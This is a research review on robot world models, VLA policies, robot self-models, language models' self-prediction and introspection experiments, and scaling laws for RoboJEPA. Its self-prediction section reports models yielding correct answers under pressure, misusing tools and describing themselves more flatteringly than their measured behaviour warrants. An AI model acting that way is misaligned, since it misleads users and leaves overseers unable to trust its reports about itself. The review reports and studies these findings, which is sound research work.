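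On the humanoid, by contrast, the WAM did worst at handling objects, and π0.5's results were closer to the WAM's than to those of GR00T, the other VLA. The WAM and GR00T both succeeded in all 30 tests of movements such as walking and sitting down, while π0.5 failed at walking and at bending fully. So we can't predict much about how well a policy will work from whether it uses a language or a video backbone.

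In the simulated kitchens, the WAM led by four successes out of 240, which could easily be chance. The WAM's video generator had 14 billion parameters and the VLA's vision-language model had 4 billion, so the WAM needed a much larger backbone to get about the same result. With a smaller video generator of 5 billion parameters, the WAM had trouble using more video of people to improve its predictions of robot movements.

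As Yuan and colleagues increased the share of human video from 1 to 100 percent, both models got better at predicting where the robot's wrists should go, but their predictions of finger positions did not improve consistently. The researchers suspect that errors in tracking people's fingers and differences between human and robot hands are the cause. A robot might therefore learn from human video how to reach for a mug, but still need robot data to learn how to close its fingers around the handle.

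The training objective had a clearer effect than the type of backbone. *TAPESTRY* (2026) trained a video model with different objectives. It succeeded 78 percent of the time when it learned to predict video and actions jointly, 36 percent with separate objectives for each, and 0 percent without the video objective. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that adding predictions of future images or features consistently improved VLAs over training on actions alone. Abstract features from encoders such as DINOv3 helped most under unfamiliar conditions. That supports LeCun's preference for predicting features, although these policies still contain a language model.

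### Changed cameras and unfamiliar scenes

Predicting future video can also make a policy fragile. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared StarVLA, a VLA, with Fast-WAM. Neither had trained on robots before the researchers fine-tuned it for the test. Fast-WAM did better than StarVLA under conditions like those in the training data, but worse when conditions changed. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that varies the camera, lighting, objects and other conditions, StarVLA scored 74.1 percent and Fast-WAM 51.5 percent. When the camera position changed, StarVLA scored 52.5 percent and Fast-WAM 16.4 percent.

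Wang and colleagues blame pixel-level features, which are sensitive to changes in the image, and the errors that build up when a model predicts many frames. Being-H0.7, a WAM that uses V-JEPA features, scored 82.0 percent with changed cameras. But it had also trained on far more single-arm data than Wang and colleagues' model, so the features may not explain all of its advantage.

More varied data can compensate for the weakness. ABot-M0.5 predicts pixel-level video much as Fast-WAM does, but its large and varied training set helped it reach 83.4 percent on LIBERO-Plus, where the best VLA scored 89.0 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither approach is clearly better and that enough varied robot data could fix the weaknesses of both.

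This result may not contradict DreamZero's success in new places, because the tests and the training differed. DreamZero had learned from varied recordings in 22 environments, including homes, shops and restaurants, and Ye and colleagues found that such variety worked better than the same number of hours of repeated tasks. Fast-WAM had no comparable robot training before LIBERO-Plus. A household robot will face both kinds of change, since a new home has different mugs and someone may bump the camera.

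### Is the language model the obstacle?

The case against language-model backbones starts with their training data. Vision-language models learn mostly from still images and text, which can show what a mug is but rarely how it moves when pushed. Ye and colleagues argue that such a model learns what to do but not how to do it. RT-2 could carry a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it recognised the singer from web data and had learned the carrying movement from robot data. If the robot data contained no example of untying a shoelace, RT-2's knowledge of shoelaces would not supply the movement. In DreamZero's tests, pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it, whatever the instruction.

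In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of the backbone causes the trouble. They turned nine vision-language models into robot policies in the same way, adding less than 1 percent new parameters. Better general models didn't reliably make better policies. In one simulated test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent for one with 31 billion. In another simulator, though, models that answered questions about images better also controlled the robot better.

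Zhang and colleagues then froze different parts of the models during robot training, so that those parts could not learn. One of their tests counts how many tasks out of five a robot completes in a row. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 4.06 with nothing frozen and 2.82 with its vision encoder frozen. Freezing its word embeddings, the numbers that represent each text token, reduced the average only to 3.87. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the vision encoder, not the language component.

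This test supports only half of that conclusion, because word embeddings are a small part of the language component and the transformer layers that process them could still learn in every version. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict robot actions from real images, then built a policy from it with a frozen vision encoder. When only the language layers had learned from the actions, the policy succeeded 28.0 percent of the time, about the same as the 27.6 percent without this extra training. When the vision encoder had also learned from the actions, success rose to 45.7 percent. So the visual features lacked information that the robot needed, and training the language layers could not supply it.

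The remedy is to train the encoder on movements, which changes the objective and data but keeps the transformer. Simply letting the encoder learn while the policy trained gave 56.3 percent. These results come from simulators with short, simple instructions, so they can't show how much language would matter for a request such as "wash only the mugs that the guests used". Pretraining on images and text was still useful, since performance collapsed without it in two of the simulators.

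Tests on real robots support the finding that a bigger language model isn't always better. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three backbones, and only PaliGemma2 folded any shirts, although the newer Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks. *Rho* (2026), a VLA, uses a vision-language model partly because video models cost more to train and respond more slowly, though the paper acknowledges that video backbones learn more about motion. It also notes that few controlled comparisons exist between the best models of each kind.

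A language model can also supervise a separate policy, such as a VLA. For the mug, it might notice that the gripper has missed the handle and tell the VLA to try again. In Anthropic's experiments, language models handled objects far better when they could use a VLA than when they controlled the arm directly. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. Supervision still lowered the VLA's success somewhat on tasks it could already do, but the strongest models helped with tasks it could not do alone.

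These studies give little support to the idea that transformers are unsuited to control, since both kinds of backbone use them. Performance depends on what the network learns to predict and how varied its robot data is. Compute also matters for video-based policies, which needed larger networks to do well.

### What robots do reliably

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) is a February review of the abilities of autonomous robots, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Rivière and Denain judged each task by reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether a robot can cope with new objects and places.

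| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the laboratory | Physical Intelligence: 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the laboratory | Shown in unfamiliar homes, often after several tries |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits in the laboratory | Robots have done parts of the job, but none has done all of it |
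| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Robots have shown single skills such as grilling meat |

Robots were most reliable where the surroundings were controlled or small errors did no harm. A delivery robot can be 10 centimetres off course on a pavement, but a gripper with the same error will miss a mug. Figure's humanoid robot could move glasses, bowls and plates between the sink, dishwasher and cupboards, but the company had not shown it working in a new kitchen. Rivière and Denain consider transferring skills to new situations the main bottleneck, and advise assuming that a robot can't do this unless a test has shown that it can. Robots were also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, which matters less if they can work while nobody is home.

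Physical Intelligence's results show why a demonstration and a success rate are different kinds of evidence. Its robots completed a set of household challenges, including unlocking a door with a key, within months of the challenges' publication. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the challenges' creator said he had expected some of the tasks to require a sense of force. The company's robots did them with cameras alone, after learning from many demonstrations. But Rivière and Denain report that the robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time across these challenges. The company also did not show the robot opening other locks.

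Several releases since then consist mainly of demonstrations. In May, Genesis AI (2026) published a video of its system GENE-26.5 cracking an egg with one hand and preparing a 20-step meal. 1X showed NEO ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door, tasks with no examples in its robot data. These videos show that the movements are possible, but not how often they succeed or how many attempts came before.

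Companies have reported success rates for some of the newest systems, and these also need careful reading. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) introduced DYNA-2, a WAM pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video of people. The company says larger-scale pretraining raised success in precise manufacturing tasks from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent, and that DYNA-2 can work at new sites without further training. On November 29, EngineAI (2026) presented Awaken-HI, a VLA for humanoids pretrained on 50,000 hours of human movement. Its reported success rate of 90 percent is for new combinations of instructions, and a robot that has learned "pick up the mug" and "walk to the sink" could pass such a test in a kitchen it already knows.

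Wang and colleagues' tests from September were less encouraging. Their WAM, OpenWAM-α, succeeded in 82.5 percent of 120 attempts at six tasks with a single real arm, compared with 55.0 percent for π0.5. With a robotic hand absent from its pretraining data, it succeeded at collecting shuttlecocks in 6 of 10 attempts under familiar conditions, but in 4 of 15 under changed conditions. π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 and 3 of 15, respectively.

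They also tested six policies on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 18 tasks for real two-armed robots. OpenWAM-α did best with an average success rate of 24.4 percent, followed by π0.5 with 12.8 percent. None of the six completed the task of hanging up mugs even once.

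## Self-models of body, abilities and internal state

A policy can control a robot carrying a mug without any explicit description of the robot. This becomes a problem when the robot changes, for example when a finger bends or a grip pad wears smooth. The robot then has to work out that the fault is in its own body, not the mug. Since 2006, engineers have built robots that can do this, sometimes with very little data. Knowledge of abilities and internal states is harder to test. Researchers study it mainly in language models, which can describe themselves fluently using only what people have written about AI.

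### Learning a body from movement

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It had eight motors and two tilt sensors, but its program did not specify how its parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate self-models, which were simulated bodies that would have tilted in roughly the same way. It then searched for the movement for which their predictions differed most. If half the candidates predicted that a movement would tip the robot left and half predicted right, making that movement would rule out half of them. Bongard told Scientific American that the process was roughly like natural selection among self-models.

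After 16 movements, the robot used its best self-model to plan how to move forward. The plan worked on the real body, although the distances differed somewhat from the predictions. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model in the same way and found a limping gait. Methods that learn by trial and error on the real robot usually need far more physical tests. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) lists two such methods that took 80 minutes and three hours.

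The choice of movements mattered more than the amount of computation. The robot was less likely to infer its shape correctly when it used 16 random movements, even with about the same computation, some 250,000 simulations. The problem was also made easier by limiting the robot to flat arrangements of eight parts and, after the damage, letting it change only the lengths of the parts in its self-model.

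Later self-models use cameras. The one in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) predicts the three-dimensional shape of the robot's body. The robot detects damage when the error between this prediction and its current shape is much larger than it was when the body was intact. It then searches for the change that best explains the new shape, so that its operators can identify the kind of damage, and updates the model with a small amount of new data.

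Hu, Lin and Lipson extended the approach to video in *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2023), which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2025. Their robot watched its own movements to learn a simulation that predicts how its body will move through space. It used the simulation to plan movements, detect abnormalities and recover from damage.

MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a system, published in Nature in 2025, that learns how a robot's body responds to commands. In one demonstration, a soft hand without any sensors curls its fingers around a small object while a single camera watches. For small movements, the relationship that such a system has to learn is

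Δx = J·Δu

Here Δu is the change in the motor commands, Δx is the resulting movement of a point on the body, and J is a table of how strongly each motor moves that point. If one motor moves a fingertip 2 millimetres per unit of command, the controller sends 3 units to move it 6 millimetres. If the fingertip moves only 3 millimetres because the material has stretched, the camera shows the difference and the controller can send more. This method suits soft robots because engineers find it hard to write equations for a body that bends everywhere.

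A robot can also adapt its controller without modelling its body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that such methods often assume the damaged robot still behaves much like a simulation of the intact one. Self-modelling needs more samples but can handle much larger changes. A household robot with a worn grip pad might only need to grip harder, while one with a broken finger could need a new way to hold a mug.

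Compute was not the main limit for these body models, since a simple version worked on 2006 computers. But the models describe only geometry and movement, so a robot can locate its fingers exactly and still be unable to predict whether they can hold a wet mug.

### Predicting success and failure

Estimates of ability can be poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match actual success rates, or have poor discrimination, meaning they don't separate likely successes from likely failures. Suppose a robot estimates a 90 percent chance of holding any mug but succeeds 60 percent of the time. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and its estimates don't help it choose between mugs. If it instead estimates 95 percent for dry mugs and 85 percent for wet ones, which it drops more often, its average may still be 30 points too high, but the estimates help it choose the safer mug.

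Barkan (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every language model tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along, and reasoning models did no better than others.

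Barkan also tested whether models would turn down tasks when failure carried a penalty. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so the poor decisions came from overconfident estimates. Suppose a robot gains 1 point for carrying a mug to the sink and loses 3 for breaking it. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75 percent. If it estimates 85 percent, it expects to gain 0.4 points per attempt, but if its true chance is 60 percent, it loses 0.6 points on average. Some models became less overconfident and made better decisions after seeing records of their failures in the prompt, but others did not.

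*Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks. Before acting, each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

The two small models were more overconfident than the large one, GLM-5.2, but they also differed from each other by 16 or 17 points, even though their names indicate equal size. Such differences can come partly from skill, because a model that gets better at a task while its estimates stay the same becomes less overconfident without learning anything about itself. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

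Tests of whether a model can judge its own knowledge must not let it use its answer as a clue. *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks a model in a separate turn whether it could have answered a question correctly, to keep its earlier reasoning from influencing the judgement. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) recounts a 2022 result in which models learned through training, with some success, to predict whether they knew an answer without referring to the answer itself.

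A system may estimate its own abilities well without having self-knowledge. A wet mug is harder for nearly every gripper to hold than a dry one, so a robot could rank the two correctly from general knowledge. But it would need information about itself in particular to know that its left grip pad is worn. Researchers test for self-knowledge by comparing a system's predictions about itself with predictions that someone else could make.

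### Predicting one's own behaviour

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own state that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can know about without observing their own behaviour. It also describes a language model that only seems to have such access to its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. When asked about its temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reports a high one whatever the true setting, a guess anyone could make from reading the sentence.

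*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model does. The models had to predict, for example, whether the first model's answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The researchers fine-tuned both models to predict the first model's answers, using records of its actual behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, and it remained accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks.

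The first model may have done this by simulation, starting to compute the answer it would give and reporting a property of that answer. This would use information the second model lacks, but wouldn't require a separate description of the first model's habits. A robot could likewise predict how it will grip a mug by running the control program it uses for gripping without moving its hand.

The comparison is also difficult when models are similar. Two models that agree on 95 percent of questions can predict each other almost as well as they predict themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for this in 21 open models by checking whether a model's statements about sentences matched its own internal probabilities better than those of a very similar model. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity explained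 most of the apparent advantage of self-reports.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models could predict their own behavior better than other models could predict it, without being fine-tuned to do so. In one task, models predicted a particular word of an answer before writing it. In another, GPT-5.2 had to forecast, without writing out any reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Its forecasts matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate answers did. However, in a different model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a forecast spread attention more widely over the dilemma. The request may simply have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully, which would improve the forecast without requiring self-knowledge.

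The largest test of self-prediction gave mostly negative results. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 models from six developers on nine tests for behaviours such as giving up a correct answer under pressure or misusing a tool. The models then predicted how often they would do these things in different situations. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates means the predictions follow the measured rates perfectly, and 0 means there is no linear relationship between them.

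| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about the model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions, question about the model itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
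| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. Its answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). A model predicted itself better when it could see its measured behaviour in other situations, but a different model given the same record predicted it better still. The word "you" in the question mainly made the answers more flattering. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. For ability, where a high score is flattering, they rated themselves higher than AI agents in general, which may help explain the overconfidence that Barkan found.

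Three frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, although the study can't rule out a small improvement. The models mostly found the same school subjects hard, so that test could show little self-knowledge. They differed greatly in how they followed company policies as customer-service agents, but their self-descriptions missed most of these differences too.

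Blandfort and Pawar suggest why their findings differ from those of Binder and colleagues. A model that computes an answer to one prompt may already represent that answer internally, and training can connect this representation to a report. But no single computation stores how often the model gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations. When they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves. The training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it.

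A robot faces the same difficulty. It may represent its current grip, but it can't learn from one attempt how often it succeeds with wet mugs. It needs a record of many attempts. Its developers could store that record in an external memory and update it after each attempt, which would change the system's design but not the type of network. Blandfort and Pawar think such a system could describe itself accurately without introspection.

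### Detecting an inserted concept

Researchers can control a network's internal state directly and then check whether the network reports the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models. To obtain a pattern for a concept such as "bread", he recorded a model's features for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for prompts about other words. He then added this pattern, v, to the features h in one layer while the model answered a question:

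h′ = h + α·v

The constant α sets the strength of the insertion. The researchers told the model that they might insert "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the insertion from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

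The yes-or-no question matters because a network that researchers push towards "bread" may say "bread" without registering anything about its own state. Lindsey also found that the insertions did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a robot's problem of telling which changes it caused itself. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's features before that word, the model accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model therefore used its earlier internal state, as well as the text, to judge whether it had produced the word.

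Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model that detects an insertion may have detected only that something was unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its features unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's main result, often reported an inserted thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

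Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also acknowledge that a system could monitor its internal state without identifying what changed it. For example, a robot might correctly detect that its position estimate is unreliable without determining whether the camera or the lighting is at fault. So the result shows that success in Lindsey's test is not enough to establish introspection, though it does not show that these models lack it.

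*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the open model Gemma3-27B detects insertions. Many features in the layers just after the insertion respond to unusual patterns and suppress a smaller set of later features, called gates, which normally push the model towards answering "No". When the researchers restored the gates to their normal level, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The model named the inserted concept through a largely separate process. The detection process looks like an anomaly detector, which fits the objection from Singh and colleagues. However, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that components involved in detecting anomalies also help trained models report signals that arise without an insertion.

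### The effect of training

The ability to detect insertions depended strongly on the training method. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers publish every training stage. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a positive number means the model could tell insertions from normal trials.

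| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, official version | −11.5 points |
| More supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| DPO, official version | +9.8 points |
| DPO, researchers' own version | +14.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |

The effect depended on comparing better and worse answers during training and did not require any particular topic in the training data. This suggests that the training objective was responsible, though the research does not explain why the comparison has this effect.

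Later training, which often teaches chatbots to deny having thoughts, can also hide the ability. Removing the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection at a fixed strength from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Adding one small trained vector to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, with no false alarms.

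A prompt can improve a model's introspection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses about which of nine concepts they had inserted carried 1.05 bits of information, up from 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry about 3.17 bits, so the model had partial information about the concept.

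A model that can be trained to report an internal state may not report it without that training. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) inserted a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and remained readable where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the pattern without error, but without that training, its reports exceeded those in matched control trials only once, by 2.2 percentage points.

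Training can also produce a shortcut that researchers call causal bypass, in which an insertion causes the correct report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report describes. A robot's low-battery light, for example, could run on a timer and be right most days without measuring the battery. Researchers therefore increasingly examine the path inside the network as well as the accuracy of the answer.

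The effect of size is less clear. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models that Lindsey tested, did best, but the other models' results did not closely follow their capability. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports null results for eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and warns against extending them to frontier models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Most of the positive evidence comes from states that researchers inserted into the models, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can report ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about where a mug is.

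These experiments test functions and don't establish whether a system has feelings. Lindsey does not address whether the models have subjective experience, and inserting a pattern associated with pain doesn't show that the model feels pain. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* notes that other AI systems can estimate the uncertainty of their own perception, but that people associate this less with consciousness. Chalmers lists self-models among the things consciousness might require, but a robot that models its gripper accurately may have no experience.

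### Joining the self-model to a world model

A robot needs these kinds of self-knowledge together with a world model, because the result of a movement depends on both the body and the surroundings. Some recent world models treat the body very simply. In RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues use no learned component to predict the sensed state of the robot's arm. Depending on the robot, the model either adds the commanded movement to the current state or sets the state to zero:

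s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t, or s_t = 0

Suppose the arm is at 30 centimetres and the command is to move 5 centimetres further, but the edge of the sink stops it after 2. The formula gives 35 centimetres, but the true position is 32. The next sensor reading corrects the error, but a plan that continues from the predicted position starts 3 centimetres off.

RoboJEPA still learns something about the body, because it predicts the features of camera images that show the arm as well as the mug. It also receives a label for the type of robot and its controls, but the label would stay the same if damage bent one of the robot's fingers. To detect the damage and adjust to it, the robot would have to compare its predictions with what the camera shows, as the self-modelling robots do, and then update the model.

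In the maze task that Zhang and colleagues gave H-JEPA, the higher levels keep the robot's location but lose the position of its legs. That helps with route planning, but an injured leg affects which routes are possible. A high-level planner with no information about the legs could choose a corridor the robot can no longer walk through, unless the lower level signals that the subgoal is out of reach.

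*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) comes closer to a joint model. A legged robot learned to predict its own movement from its onboard camera's view and its motor commands. A second network estimated from the camera images how the robot had actually moved. When the researchers replaced a hind leg with a damaged one, the predictions stopped matching the estimates, and the robot retrained its self-model until they matched again. It could then walk forward. The model links the body to what the camera sees, but a large prediction error isn't enough to identify the cause, because a healthy robot on a slippery floor could move as badly as a damaged one on carpet.

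In agents that practise inside a world model, such as Dreamer, the critic's predictions of future reward already give a simple estimate of the agent's abilities. If a robot's policy often drops wet mugs, a well-trained critic should give a lower value to a state in which the gripper holds one. But this single number combines the robot's skill with the difficulty of the situation, so it can't show whether the robot should dry the mug, practise its grip or ask someone to replace a worn gripper pad.

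Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's method suggests one way to separate these causes. In their experiments, the more the candidate self-models disagreed, the less accurate they tended to be, so the robot had a rough measure of its own uncertainty. If a mug slips, a household robot could consider two explanations, a wet handle or a worn pad, and choose an action for which they predict different results. If it picks up a dry mug and that slips too, the pad is probably worn. Doing this in a real kitchen would require a system that connects its body model to its world model, and recordings in which both the robot's body and the objects around it change.

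## Training compute and data in the scaling studies

A scaling study tests whether robot models would keep improving if developers enlarged them, which comparing two or three models can't show. Researchers train one design at many sizes, fit a curve to the smaller models' results and check how well it predicts the larger models' results. Such studies now exist for both world models and policies.

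### RoboJEPA's scaling law

The most thorough study of a robot world model is RoboJEPA, which Meta published in October 2026. Zholus and colleagues trained it in eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 types of robot, including single arms and humanoids. Training compute ranged from 2 × 10^19 to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps). Every size used the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, so the results show the effect of enlarging the predictor but not the effect of enlarging the encoder.

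To measure the error, the researchers gave each model an initial camera view and a robot's recorded actions, and let it predict the next nine steps as a rollout. They then averaged the absolute differences between the predicted features and those of the real frames. The test scenes were new to the models. Some came from DROID's real recordings and others from RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. For each amount of compute, the researchers kept the lowest error that any model size achieved. These points followed what they call a second-order power law:

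L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

C is still the training compute and E the irreducible error. The exponent now changes with C, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the error above E than the previous increase did. With a fixed exponent, every tenfold increase would remove the same share.

For DROID, the published values are E = 0.218, A = 7.96 × 10^−19, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. At 10^22 FLOP, ln C is 50.66, so the exponent is 1.91 − 0.02308 × 50.66, or about 0.741. A·C^0.741 is about 0.016, and adding E gives an error of about 0.23.

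| Training compute (FLOP) | Error | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.29 | 0.070 |
| 10^21 | 0.26 | 0.038 |
| 10^22 | 0.23 | 0.016 |
| 10^23 | 0.22 | 0.005 |

The published coefficients are rounded, and the rounding of α alone could change the values in the last column by roughly a quarter. Even so, if the formula is right, unlimited compute with the same recordings and training method would lower the error only from about 0.223 at 10^23 FLOP to a floor of about 0.218.

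However, the height of the floor depends on which formula is used. Zholus and colleagues fitted four formulas to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and checked how well each predicted the errors of the two largest models.

| Formula | Floor on DROID | Average miss for the two largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power law | 0.182 | 0.0020 |
| Second-order power law | 0.218 | 0.0006 |
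| Broken power law (the slope changes once) | About 0.2 | 0.0010 |
| Unified law (size and data entered separately) | 0.098 | 0.0014 |

Up to 10^22 FLOP, the ordinary power law gives almost the same errors as the second-order law. At 10^23 FLOP, the ordinary law is still 0.037 above its own floor, which leaves far more room for improvement than the second-order law does. The second-order law predicted the largest models best, so it is the better guide for now. But it is a fit to the measurements with no theory behind it. Below about 10^18 FLOP, it implies that more compute makes the error larger, so it may also fail far above the tested range.

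### The order in which skills appear

An error of 0.23 is little indication of what a robot can do, so the researchers also had the models plan a robot's movements in simulated kitchens that were not in the training data.

| Skill | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Moving the empty gripper to a given position | About 10^20 FLOP |
| Doing so while holding a banana, a can or a mug | About 3 × 10^20 FLOP |
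| Reaching around an appliance such as a coffee machine | From 10^21 FLOP, levelling off near 10^22 |
| Pushing a bag of flour across the counter | About 10^22 FLOP |

The order is plausible. The gripper follows the robot's commands, and an object in its grip moves with it. A bag on the counter moves only when something touches it, and how far it slides depends on the contact. In this test the robot's arm also started and finished in the same position, so a model had to predict that pushing the bag would change the scene.

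These results favour the compute view, because models of one design gained new skills as compute grew. They also show that small differences in error can matter a great deal. However, pushing was scored leniently. The task was to move the bag 10 to 15 centimetres, but any movement towards the target counted as a success.

### Longer rollouts and a different encoder

More compute was not enough for the harder skills. When the researchers first trained the models on rollouts of only two steps, the reward for reaching around an obstacle rose only loosely with compute, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. They then changed the last phase of training to use rollouts of ten steps and include some images at twice the resolution. After this change, the reward rose predictably with compute, though the smallest models still left the gripper stuck on the wrong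 side of the obstacle.

For the largest model, a training step with the new objective took about 3.3 times as much compute as one with the old objective. Above roughly 10^21 FLOP, the new objective still gave a lower error for the same total compute. It also lowered the level at which the error would stop falling, although the researchers added no recordings. Zholus and colleagues describe this as an improvement through compute alone, but with the old objective the error would have levelled off higher however much compute they added. So part of the limit was the training objective, which is one of the three meanings of architecture. The researchers also raised the image resolution, so sharper images might account for some of the gain.

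The choice of encoder also affected training. The project began with V-JEPA 2, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2.1. With it, predictors above a certain size often collapsed, and adding data often made training unstable. Published tests of the two encoders may explain why.

| Test | V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions in video | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Judging whether events are physically possible | 66.0% | 58.8% |
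| Outlining objects (higher is better) | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.642 | 0.307 |

The newer encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, is no better at recognising actions and worse at intuitive physics, but far better at locating things. Zholus and colleagues suspect that a scalable world model needs features that describe each part of the image precisely, more than it needs features linked to physical understanding. Terver and colleagues similarly found that encoders that separate objects sharply led to better plans. But the comparison between the older and newer encoders was not controlled. V-JEPA 2.1 has twice as many parameters and was trained with a different recipe, so its size could be part of the explanation. A developer who had tried only the older encoder might have concluded that robot world models don't scale.

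### Results on a real arm

The researchers also tested RoboJEPA on a real robot arm with two cameras. RoboJEPA received one picture of the final state, such as a cup held above the table, and no intermediate goals. For reference, they ran two VLAs, including π0.5, on the same type of robot.

| Model | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30% | 2% | 17% |
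| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Larger models were clearly better at grasping and lifting objects. Small models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed. Larger models could also recover from a bad first approach. In picking and placing, the smallest model succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts and the largest in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

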